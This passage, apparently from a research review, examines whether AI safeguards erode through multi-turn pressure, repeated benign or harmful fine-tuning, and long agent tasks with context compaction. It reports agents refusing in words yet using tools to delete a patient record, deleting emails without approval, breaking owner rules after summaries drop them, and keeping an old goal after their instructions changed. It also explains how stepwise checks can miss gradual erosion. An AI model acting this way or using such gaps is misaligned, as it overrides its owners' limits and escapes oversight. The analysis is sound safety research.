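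The evidence that a force pulls the models back is weaker than the evidence that their drift curves are flat. Dongre and colleagues compared each turn's drift with the change that followed and found that drift tended to fall after a high value. For Llama-3.1-70B the fitted slope was close to −1, but random variation around a fixed average gives the same slope, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more typical one. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders the slope was −2.4. Taken literally, each deviation would cause a larger one in the opposite direction, so drift would swing more and more widely. These estimates come from short conversations and are probably too noisy to describe the underlying process.

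The rewriting task resembles an attack in that the user pushes harder and harder against stated limits, but those limits concern style, and nobody trained the models to maintain them as they would a safety behavior. The user follows a script and doesn't look for weak points. In the customer simulations, nobody tries to move the model away from its goal. Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical settings to future work.

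A stable level of drift also isn't necessarily safe. A shop that always ends up selling mugs for $17 has reached an equilibrium, but its owner has still lost money. The measure covers every token, so it could stay flat while the chance of one rare but dangerous reply rises from 0.25% to 5%.

### How to tell accumulation from equilibrium

Short tests can mislead. The table shows the chance that each of three invented models complies. All three start at log-odds of −6 and receive a first turn worth 0.6. In the first model, every turn counts equally. In the second, later turns count for less, with a at 0.5. In the third, each turn adds 0.6, but a fifth of the accumulated evidence fades before the next turn.

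| Turns | Equal steps | Later turns count for less | Earlier turns fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 95% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | 4.7% |
| 225 | nearly 100% | 95% | 4.7% |

After fifteen turns, the model whose evidence fades looks more dangerous than the one that discounts later turns, but only the second will eventually give way. Telling them apart would take much longer conversations. An experiment should also report log-odds as well as success rates, because when the probability of success is low, log-odds can rise steadily while the success rate barely changes.

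Changing the step size would give a quicker answer. If evidence accumulates, doubling what each turn adds reduces the number of turns needed to reach the crossover from ten to five with equal steps, and from 100 to 25 with the discount. If evidence fades, doubling the steps raises the final level from 4.7% to 50%, and steps below a certain size would never succeed, however many turns the attacker took.

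An attacker could also pause and talk about something unrelated for ten turns. The earlier evidence should keep its effect if evidence accumulates, but lose about nine-tenths of it if evidence fades. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Qwen returned to its usual character after a few ordinary questions, which looks like fading. But those questions might also have been evidence that the conversation was ordinary. A fair test would need filler text that favors neither side, and nobody knows in advance which text that is.

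Varying the timing of a reminder avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a reminder lowers the log-odds by 3. With equal steps, the log-odds are −3 after ten turns whether the reminder came at turn two or turn eight. If the reminder's effect fades like the effects of other turns, a reminder at turn eight still lowers the log-odds by 1.9 at turn ten, while one at turn two lowers them by only 0.5.

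## Do small training updates strip safeguards that resist a large one?

The effects of fine-tuning last beyond a single conversation, unlike a concession won in chat. If safety behavior in the weights resisted abrupt attacks but eroded under gradual ones, a series of small harmful training jobs should remove it even when one large job fails to.

A single fine-tuning job can strip a model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on about ten harmful examples, and it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a sign of how fragile safety training is. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), another team removed GPT-4's safeguards in 2024 with 340 examples. A company that screens training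 files would probably notice ten openly harmful examples, but that protection comes from the screening rather than from the model's weights.

Even a short training job is incremental, in that the software changes the model's weights slightly after each small batch of examples to make the desired responses more probable. A job with 1,600 examples in batches of eight makes 200 such updates. One large job and many small ones therefore differ less in the size of their updates than in how often the developer stops to check the model.

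### A hundred harmless examples

Even harmless training data can weaken safeguards. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models on examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

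| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

When all the weights could change, training on a hundred examples, which took about 25 updates, did at least as much damage as training on five thousand. With LoRA, a hundred examples did no damage, but thousands did, especially to Llama. Gradual erosion is easier to see with LoRA because full fine-tuning leaves little of the safeguards after only a hundred examples.

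The harsh training also lowered Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, so its effects were not limited to safety. Additional safety training gave limited protection. Guo, Chen and colleagues first trained a copy of Llama on about 10,000 refusals, which reduced its unsafe answers to zero, but training on the same hundred harmless examples then raised them to 59.6%.

Repair was just as quick. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the training run on a hundred examples, and fifty were enough after the run on 5,000. In one damaged Llama model, starting the reply with a refusal phrase reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9%. This fits the earlier finding that safety behavior depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response.

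A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning may still internally distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight open models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points in 84 of these versions. Yet when applied at the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

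The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the reply begins, where the representations of harmful requests had moved toward those of harmless ones. They had moved furthest for the requests that the model went on to answer. The typical separation between the two groups was 38% of its original size in the versions that had lost refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Like the multi-turn attacks that Husieva and Alvarez studied, harmless fine-tuning seems to weaken the link between representing harm and refusing it.

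The effect on refusals depended heavily on what the training data asked for. General instructions weakened refusals in most of the LoRA runs, while math problems and medical exam questions mostly left them unchanged. Results also varied by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each LoRA run three times with different random seeds, and compliance differed between repetitions by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A single run is therefore weak evidence of small differences between training methods.

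### Why ordinary training reaches the sensitive weights

Damage from math problems or recipes is surprising, given how many weights a model has. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, begin with an argument that it should hardly ever happen. They measure the loss of safety as the drop in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal safe responses. Close to the original weights, this is approximately

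loss ≈ ½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the list of changes to the weights, and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each combination of changes affects the safe responses. Such a combination is called a direction. In most directions F is close to zero, so the model can move a long way without losing safety. A few directions are very sensitive.

A random update would almost always miss the sensitive directions. If a model has n weights and d sensitive directions, then on average only d/n of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. With 8 billion weights and 8,000 sensitive directions (invented numbers), that is one part in a million. Since the loss depends on squared length, the update would do about a millionth of the damage of an equally large one entirely in those directions. Bach and colleagues describe supporting experiments by Peng and colleagues, in which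 small random changes to the weights left a model's safety intact, but safety collapsed abruptly once the changes passed a certain size.

Real updates follow the gradient of the training task rather than random directions. For some tasks, the gradient points partly along the sensitive directions from the start. The model then moves along them in proportion to the training time t, and the loss grows as t², so doubling the training time quadruples the loss.

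Springer and colleagues are more interested in tasks whose gradient initially avoids the sensitive directions. The gradient changes as the weights change, so the path can bend. Early in training, the total movement is approximately

−t × g + ½ × t² × Hg

where g is the gradient at the start and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may have almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second can have a large one. A car that sets off parallel to a cliff with its wheels slightly turned gets closer to the edge in the same way, slowly at first and then faster. Movement along the sensitive directions grows with t², and because the loss depends on the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by sixteen.

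The theorem gives a minimum rate of growth for only the early part of training, and it assumes that the path bends toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the resulting damage "structurally inevitable", but that is true only when their conditions hold. They didn't measure the bending because doing so for a large model takes too much computation. In 54 of the 138 versions that Cao and colleagues trained, compliance rose by less than ten points or not at all, so serious damage is evidently avoidable for some combinations of model and data.

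The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* test other parts of the theory. They confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When all the weights could change, most of the datasets that did the most harm moved the weights further along those directions than the harmless datasets did. With LoRA, this relationship was unclear. The experiments examine the weights only after training, so they don't test whether the loss grows with the fourth power of time.

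Their harm scores also vary more than the word "inevitable" suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 4.51 after full training on openly harmful data. Full training on a hundred math problems raised the score only to 1.38, and training on the same problems with LoRA left it at 1.10.

### Is there a stable period before the collapse?

A loss that grows with t⁴ is almost flat at first. One-eighth of the way through training, it would have reached only 1/4,096 of its final value, and a developer who tested the model then would find nothing wrong. Springer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly, but they also cite one in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps.

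Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked safety throughout training. They fine-tuned three open models with LoRA on 5,000 examples from each of two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and had another model score the safety of the responses. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the score slipped from about 5 to 4 early in training and then fell below 1. Safety declined slowly and then quickly in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and more evenly in the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca.

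Cao and colleagues found much earlier damage. In their runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 of 200 steps.

The two results may be compatible. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was forty times higher in the runs by Cao and colleagues. If movement is roughly proportional to the learning rate, their first 25 steps moved the weights about as far as 1,000 of the roughly 6,250 steps in the slower runs. A stable period could have ended before step 25. Such a period would still be a poor safety margin, because a developer who picked an ordinary learning rate might never see it.

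A slow decline in safety followed by a fast one doesn't confirm the fourth-power law, because steady additions to the log-odds of complying would produce the same pattern, as in the conversation examples. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the log-probability of safe responses at many points early in training and check whether its drop grows sixteenfold when training time doubles.

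### Safety after each round of training

Companies often adapt one model several times, for example to medicine and then to law. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. After each round they computed a safety score out of 100 that combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. They compared ordinary LoRA training with SafeAnchor, their own method for protecting safety.

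| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary training, safety fell by 13, 17 and 18 points in the first three rounds. Guo, Wu and Yiu describe this as compounding erosion, but the losses grew only slightly from round to round, and the last two rounds did less damage, probably because little safety remained to lose. The evidence is stronger that the damage accumulated and that no round undid it.

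SafeAnchor estimates which directions in the LoRA weights are sensitive and removes most or all of each update's movement along them. After every round it estimates the directions again. It also tests the model on 200 harmful requests, and if the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original model's, it runs a short repair job on safety examples.

Most of SafeAnchor's benefit came from blocking weight changes in the sensitive directions. In the three-round test, this raised the final score from 43.6 to 82.4, and the rest of the method raised it to 85.2. Springer and colleagues warn that a fixed estimate of these directions goes out of date as the weights change. When SafeAnchor kept using its first estimate, the final score was 80.1, about five points lower. This supports the warning, but the method still kept most of its benefit over three rounds.

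SafeAnchor's own losses show how small steps can pass unnoticed. It lost no more than 2.7 points in any round, but 9.8 points over all five. A company that accepted any round with a loss of less than three points would have approved every one of them.

The safety lost in one round of training can also depend on the rounds before it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German news summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. After every order, the models complied with harmful requests more often than they had at the start. On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

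Training on the science questions first raised Llama's compliance only from 5.8% to 10.4%. Training on them third raised it from 30.4% to 43.3% in one order and to 52.1% in the other. A vendor who tested this training job on the original model would have badly underestimated its effect on a model that had already been through other rounds. A later round sometimes partly reversed the damage, as when training on code last reduced Mistral's compliance from 72.9% to 57.9% in one order. In the *SafeAnchor* tests, however, the order of subjects made almost no difference to ordinary fine-tuning.

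Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried mixing 500 safety-related examples into each round of 5,000. Training directly on model answers to these examples, mostly refusals, cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 1.0%, but the model then refused 66.4% of harmless requests that only looked dangerous, up from 13.0% originally. When they instead trained the model to reproduce the original model's output probabilities on the same examples, harmful compliance ended at 46.7% and mistaken refusals at 18.1%, both fairly close to where they began. Matching the original model prevents drift but also preserves its faults, which in Mistral's case included frequent compliance with harmful requests.

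Safety repairs may also become less effective when repeated. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated harmful training and safety training on Llama 3.1 for five rounds. Each round of safety training tended to leave the model a little less safe than the previous one had, and each round of harmful training left it somewhat less unsafe, so both kinds of training seemed to lose some of their effect.

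### The same data in one job or in many

None of these experiments isolates the effect of splitting up the training. Each round in *SafeAnchor* adds 5,000 examples, so a model that has had more rounds has also had more training. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on all the data at once and another on the same data in several jobs. No published study appears to have been designed for this comparison.

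The closest available figures come from two experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. In one, the first job trained each model on 5,000 code examples. In the other, they trained each model on 5,000 examples from the same dataset in three consecutive jobs. Mistral's harmful compliance rose by 7.1 points after that first job and by 17.5 points after the three consecutive jobs. Llama's rose by 24.6 and 22.9 points, respectively.

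So splitting the data was associated with more damage to one model and slightly less to the other. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't draw this comparison, and the two experiments may differ in other ways. The split version was also run only once per model. Given how much Cao and colleagues' results varied between random seeds, even Mistral's ten-point difference could be due to chance.

Splitting a training run into smaller jobs should give no general advantage. If the second job uses the same settings, continues through the examples from where the first stopped, and keeps the optimizer's record of recent updates, the split run performs the same calculations as a single run and ends with identical weights. Any difference must come from what changes between jobs, such as a learning rate that starts high again.

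A new LoRA job can also add a new set of weights. A single set can change the model in only a limited number of directions, but merging it into the model and then adding a second set raises that limit. A series of LoRA jobs could therefore escape some of the restriction that seems to protect models in short jobs, though no one has tested whether this explains any of the erosion.

Bach and colleagues suggest that, because safety collapses abruptly at a certain distance from the original weights, one large update might cross that boundary where many small ones would stay inside it. They didn't test this directly, but when they limited the size of the gradients while training Qwen2.5-7B on a sequence of tasks, the average attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Choosing different training examples reduced it to 10.2%.

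They conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. But their comparison is a weak test of step size, because they used AdamW, an optimizer that scales each update according to the size of recent gradients. Limiting the gradients may therefore have barely shortened the steps.

Their evidence about examples is stronger. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, using the same training settings. The examples that produced the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with middling gradients raised it only to 5.8%. The most damaging examples tended to have very short answers, unlike the long ones the model would normally give.

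### Why the starting point of a measurement matters

Splitting a training job can change the result of a check even if it has no effect on the weights. In the approximate formula for the loss, the increase is proportional to the square of the distance moved. If moving one unit in a sensitive direction raises the loss by one unit, moving ten units raises it by 100.

Suppose the model gets there in ten equal steps. Measured from the original weights, the loss is still 100. But if a developer measures each step from the last checkpoint (the weights saved at the end of the previous job), the loss from each step appears to be 1, and the ten add up to only 10. The table compares this with other paths, using directions that are all equally sensitive.

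| Path | Loss measured from the start | Losses measured from each last checkpoint, added |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ten units | 100 | 100 |
| Ten one-unit steps in the same direction | 100 | 10 |
| Ten one-unit steps in unrelated directions | 10 | 10 |
| Five one-unit steps forward, then five back | 0 | 10 |

Unrelated directions are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths add up, and both methods give 10. When steps share a direction, the total grows faster than the sum of the separate measurements. Adding separate measurements can also overstate the change, as in the last row, because steps that cancel out still count.

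Under this approximation, one step of ten units and ten steps of one unit end at the same weights and do the same damage, as the first two rows show. Small steps have an advantage only against a developer who keeps moving the reference point.

Steps needn't line up perfectly for this to matter. If the cosine of the angle between every pair of N one-unit steps is c, the loss from the start is

N + N × (N − 1) × c

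When c is only 0.1, the total loss is 19 after ten steps and 1,090 after a hundred, whereas adding up the losses measured separately for each step gives 10 and 100. A weak shared tendency that has little effect over a few jobs can account for most of the loss over many. The formula is reliable only close to the original weights, and if safety collapses abruptly further out, the real loss could be much larger.

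The problem affects measures of distance, such as how much a model's output probabilities have changed since the last checkpoint. It doesn't affect a refusal rate measured on the same test after every training job. If that rate falls from 95% to 93% and then to 91%, the two falls add up correctly to four points. But a rule that compares each result only with the previous one, and permits a two-point fall every time, would let the rate keep falling. Keeping the original model's results and comparing every new version with them solves both problems.

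*SafeAnchor* uses both reference points. Its test on harmful requests compares the refusal rate with the original model's. But during training, it penalizes changes in the model's outputs on safety examples, measured from the previous checkpoint. The penalty therefore restarts from zero each round, so it would never capture the total change in a model that moved slightly in the same direction every time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compare outputs with the original model throughout. Neither study compared the two reference points with everything else unchanged, so we don't know how much the choice matters in practice.

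### Tracking movement toward unsafe weights

Wang and colleagues measured total movement directly. They trained a copy of each model on unsafe responses, then subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights to get a "danger direction". They found a safety direction the same way, using a copy trained to prefer safe responses. Moving a model's weights along the danger direction made its responses less safe, and moving the weights along the safety direction made the responses safer.

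They then fine-tuned the original models on harmless data and calculated at each step how far the weights had moved in each direction since the start. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily toward danger but hardly moved along the safety direction. They moved further toward danger when there was more data. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B moved about 8 units toward danger and finished with a safety score of 3.8. With 50,000, it moved about 12 units and finished at −0.3.

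Tracking this movement in the weights could give developers an early warning. In the run on Dolly, Qwen3-8B had already moved about 6 units toward danger, a large change, when its safety score had fallen only from 5 to 4. Its responses still looked fairly safe, and most of the collapse was still to come.

The measure also avoids the problem in the ten-step calculation. Movement along one fixed direction adds up exactly, so ten one-unit steps toward danger total ten units whether the developer measures them together or separately, and a step back cancels a step forward. The total can still mislead if the developer replaces the danger direction after each job, or if safety fails through movement in another direction.

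Wang and colleagues used their directions to rank training examples but did not test them as an alarm. They scored each harmless example by how much more it pushed the weights toward danger than toward safety, then fine-tuned models on groups of 1,000 examples with different scores. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time after training on the highest-scoring group and 2.6% of the time after training on the lowest-scoring group. Training data can evidently pass a screen for harmful content and still seriously weaken a model's safeguards.

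An alarm would need a threshold, which these results don't provide. Safety declined in all six runs, so they can't show how far the weights move toward danger when training leaves safety intact. Cao and colleagues found that representations just before the reply changed considerably even in models that kept refusing, which suggests that some movement is normal. A useful test would include many runs in which safety holds, set the threshold on some models and datasets, and count missed failures and false alarms on others.

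## Do AI agents drift away from their limits over long tasks?

An AI agent can go past its limits even if nobody retrains it, because much of what guides it is in files, notes and summaries rather than in its weights. It can also take actions as well as write text. If the mug shop's model gives in to a customer in a chat, the owner can still refuse to honor its promise, but the same model running the shop as an agent changes the price list and sends the invoice.

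Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that input and output filters can cover a model with no memory, but an agent can do harm by combining actions it had permission to take. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for threats that build up across sessions.

A long task does not always require a long context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes between the number of steps a task takes, the amount of text a model can process at once, and memory that lasts between steps or sessions. An agent can work for days within a small context window if the software around it keeps replacing old material with summaries. Its limits then depend partly on what those summaries contain.

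Researchers use "drift" for failures with different causes. An attacker may plant misleading material where the agent will read it. Ordinary work may also put pressure on the agent to break a limit, as when customers keep complaining about a rule. Or the rule may drop out of the agent's context, so that the agent breaks it despite being no less obedient than before.

### Holding a goal under pressure

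Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested agents in a simulated hedge fund that other researchers had built in 2025. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profit. Over 30 steps it chose between profitable stocks and low-emission ones, while the simulation sent it news, market data and emails from people who objected to the fund's environmental record. If the agent began to give way, it received messages praising the change. Menon and colleagues call this adversarial pressure, but a real fund manager might get similar messages. They scored drift as

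0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. When the agent has invested everything, this is simply M/T, the share of the money in the wrong stocks. A fund with $80 million in profitable stocks and $20 million in the others scores 0.2.

The test covered six models, two of them both with and without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted. All the newer models stayed at or very near zero for the full 30 steps.

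Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had each model manage the fund for ten more steps with the same instruction to maximize profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved further from the goal, although neither had drifted when working alone. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

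We would expect this if a model treats its context as evidence about what comes next, since thirty steps of a manager buying the wrong stocks make another such purchase look ordinary. But the new model received all thirty steps in a single prompt, much like the fake dialogue in a many-shot attack, so it was not exposed to them gradually. The experiment shows that a history of drift can move a model away from its goal, but not whether the model would have produced such a history itself.

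The drift score may also slightly overstate inherited drift. It measures the whole portfolio, so an agent that takes over a fund full of the wrong stocks starts with a high score and must sell them to bring it down. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini followed a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 steps, then managed the fund for ten more before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero. Menon and colleagues count keeping the old stocks as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its entire budget, but the models could also have left the task unfinished. Wording clearly matters, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly mentioned stocks the fund already held. An unfinished task is a less plausible explanation for Qwen and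 Gemini, because their scores rose after they took over.

A model's earlier actions can also keep it from following new instructions. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. An agent may therefore continue its old behavior even after its owner tightens its rules halfway through a job.

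None of these goals is a safety behavior, and in one case drift would arguably have been an improvement. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages from administrators pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, though few people would call that safe. When models took over a history in which the agent had already drifted, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Inherited history had a weaker effect here than in the hedge fund simulation, which suggests that the hedge fund results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

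Agents can break down without anyone pressing them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up. This is evidence that lost memory does not explain every long-task failure, although these were failures of business judgment and the models are old.

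*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a widely cited paper, reports more alarming figures from 847 simulated workflows. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drifted. Rath modeled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models, and the simulation's own parameters determined which answers counted as correct. The finding that drift speeds up over time therefore describes the simulation and is no evidence about agents in real use. In the conversations that Dongre and colleagues measured, drift leveled off.

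### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's words can be a poor guide to its actions. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code, and then told them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Each model got one episode of up to ten turns. Yu and colleagues scored its text and its actions separately, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and calculated

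gap = text score − action score

A gap of +1 means the model refused in words but used its tools anyway. Four of the seven models had this gap: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 refused and didn't use the tools, so their gap was 0. Mistral-7B scored −1 because it neither refused in words nor took any unsafe action.

In one transcript, the model called the deletion unethical and illegal. It then read the patient file several times and, in its last turn, tried to run code that would have removed the record. Yu and colleagues saw similar sequences from other models, including Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. A test that scored only the text would have counted them all as refusals.

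However, a gap of +1 doesn't prove that a model tried to delete anything. A model could get the safe score for its actions only if it made no tool calls, so even opening the file ruled that score out. Three of the four models also made the same tool call at least three times in a row during the episode, which may mean they were stuck in a loop.

The software around the model probably contributed. In an ordinary chat, a refusal ends the matter unless the user tries again, but here the program continued to the next turn after a refusal. The user applied no further pressure, so if the model's resistance did erode, the agent's own loop must have caused it.

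Yu and colleagues call the pattern "safety drift", but note that they measured the gap over a whole episode and didn't directly measure change over time. The study is a pilot, with one harmful task, one attempt per model, and models that were already old when the paper appeared. It gives developers a good reason to score agents' actions as well as their words, but almost no information about how often current agents contradict themselves.

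### Dozens of actions between cause and harm

An attack on an agent can take many steps to lead to an unsafe act. In *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out harmless jobs that need a median of 97 tool calls. An automated attacker alters material that the agent will come across, such as files or stored notes, but leaves the job itself unchanged. In 10,000 runs where the agent eventually did something unsafe, the median gap between its first reading of the altered material and its first unsafe act was 37 actions, and half of the runs fell between 20 and 66. Agents typically read the material 23% of the way through the job and acted unsafely at 64%.

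A reviewer who looked only at the action just before the harm would therefore usually miss the cause. The delay, which *OpenART Arena* calls "long-horizon safety drift", isn't evidence that the agent's resistance wore down. If an agent had a constant 1.9% chance of acting unsafely at each step after reading the altered material, the median wait would be 37 actions, and half of the waits would fall between about 15 and 74. The measured range is only a little narrower, so a constant risk would produce much the same pattern.

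The structure of the job could also cause the delay. A false price in the mug shop's records does no harm until a customer orders a mug, whether or not the agent has become less careful by then. To test for erosion, researchers would have to give the agent the same unsafe opportunity at different points after it reads the altered material and see whether it becomes more likely to take it. The sample also leaves out runs in which the agent read the material and never did anything unsafe, so the median doesn't measure how long a typical agent keeps behaving safely.

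### When a summary drops the rule

Compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, can remove a limit in a single step. The summary has to record what the agent has done and what it should do next. A rule like "don't delete anything until I say so" doesn't help the agent continue the work, so it is easy to leave out. If the summary omits the rule, the agent has no record of it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models and nine simulated jobs. Each job began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company or on purchases over $100, and ended with a request that would break it. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models were never given a rule, they took the same actions 47% of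 the time, since requests like emailing someone outside the company are normally fine to carry out. The models that lost the rule were mostly just being helpful in the way they ordinarily would.

Several checks suggest that the missing text caused the violations. In tests on five models, the models never broke the rule when it was still in the compacted context, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed, and never when it was put back into the same summary.

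In another test, one model wrote the summary and a different model acted on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule in 15 trials per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke the rule when working from its own summaries, but broke it more than half the time when working from another model's. Its good record in the main test evidently came from how it summarized, so a company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could lose that protection even if it keeps the same agent.

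After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules that a model could not have guessed, but by only 6 points for widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn to respect such norms in training, and compaction doesn't change their weights. Compaction also didn't weaken rules in a system message that the software always preserved. Agents are most likely to break limits that exist only as instructions in the conversation.

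Chen kept the summaries short on purpose, so 30% is not an estimate of how often products fail. The share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23% as the maximum length fell from 300 words to 15. But the problem also appeared in LangGraph, an existing framework for building agents, where a summarizing memory raised DeepSeek's violation rate from 0% to 65% over 20 trials. An attacker can cause more violations by planting text that steers the summary. When the text was tailored to each model, the violation rate reached 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for DeepSeek.

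Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more lifelike test in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had omitted the instruction to wait in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

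When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so a missing rule can't be the whole explanation. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which a reminder might not fully correct. The agent may also have taken the word "continue" as permission, and Wang and colleagues don't seem to have tested the same message on an agent that still had its full history. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of that message, so they may include only 20 different summaries.

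In a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues placed instructions in histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Summaries of shorter histories kept far more, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Much of the text was artificial, though. One set of histories joined parts of more than a hundred unrelated conversations, and a summarizing model might reasonably treat an instruction from the first of these as out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

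### Rules lost over many summaries

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied tasks long enough to need many compactions. Agents had to recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The instructions for writing summaries explicitly asked for any constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule left out once was unlikely to return.

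The loss is gradual, but slower than the first compaction would suggest. That compaction dropped 31% of the rules, and if each later one had dropped 31% of those remaining, about 2.9 of the three would be gone by the tenth. Differences between models probably explain much of the discrepancy. Across all compactions, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing only 0.51. Models also differ in how often they compact, so the averages for later summaries may give extra weight to the models that compact most.

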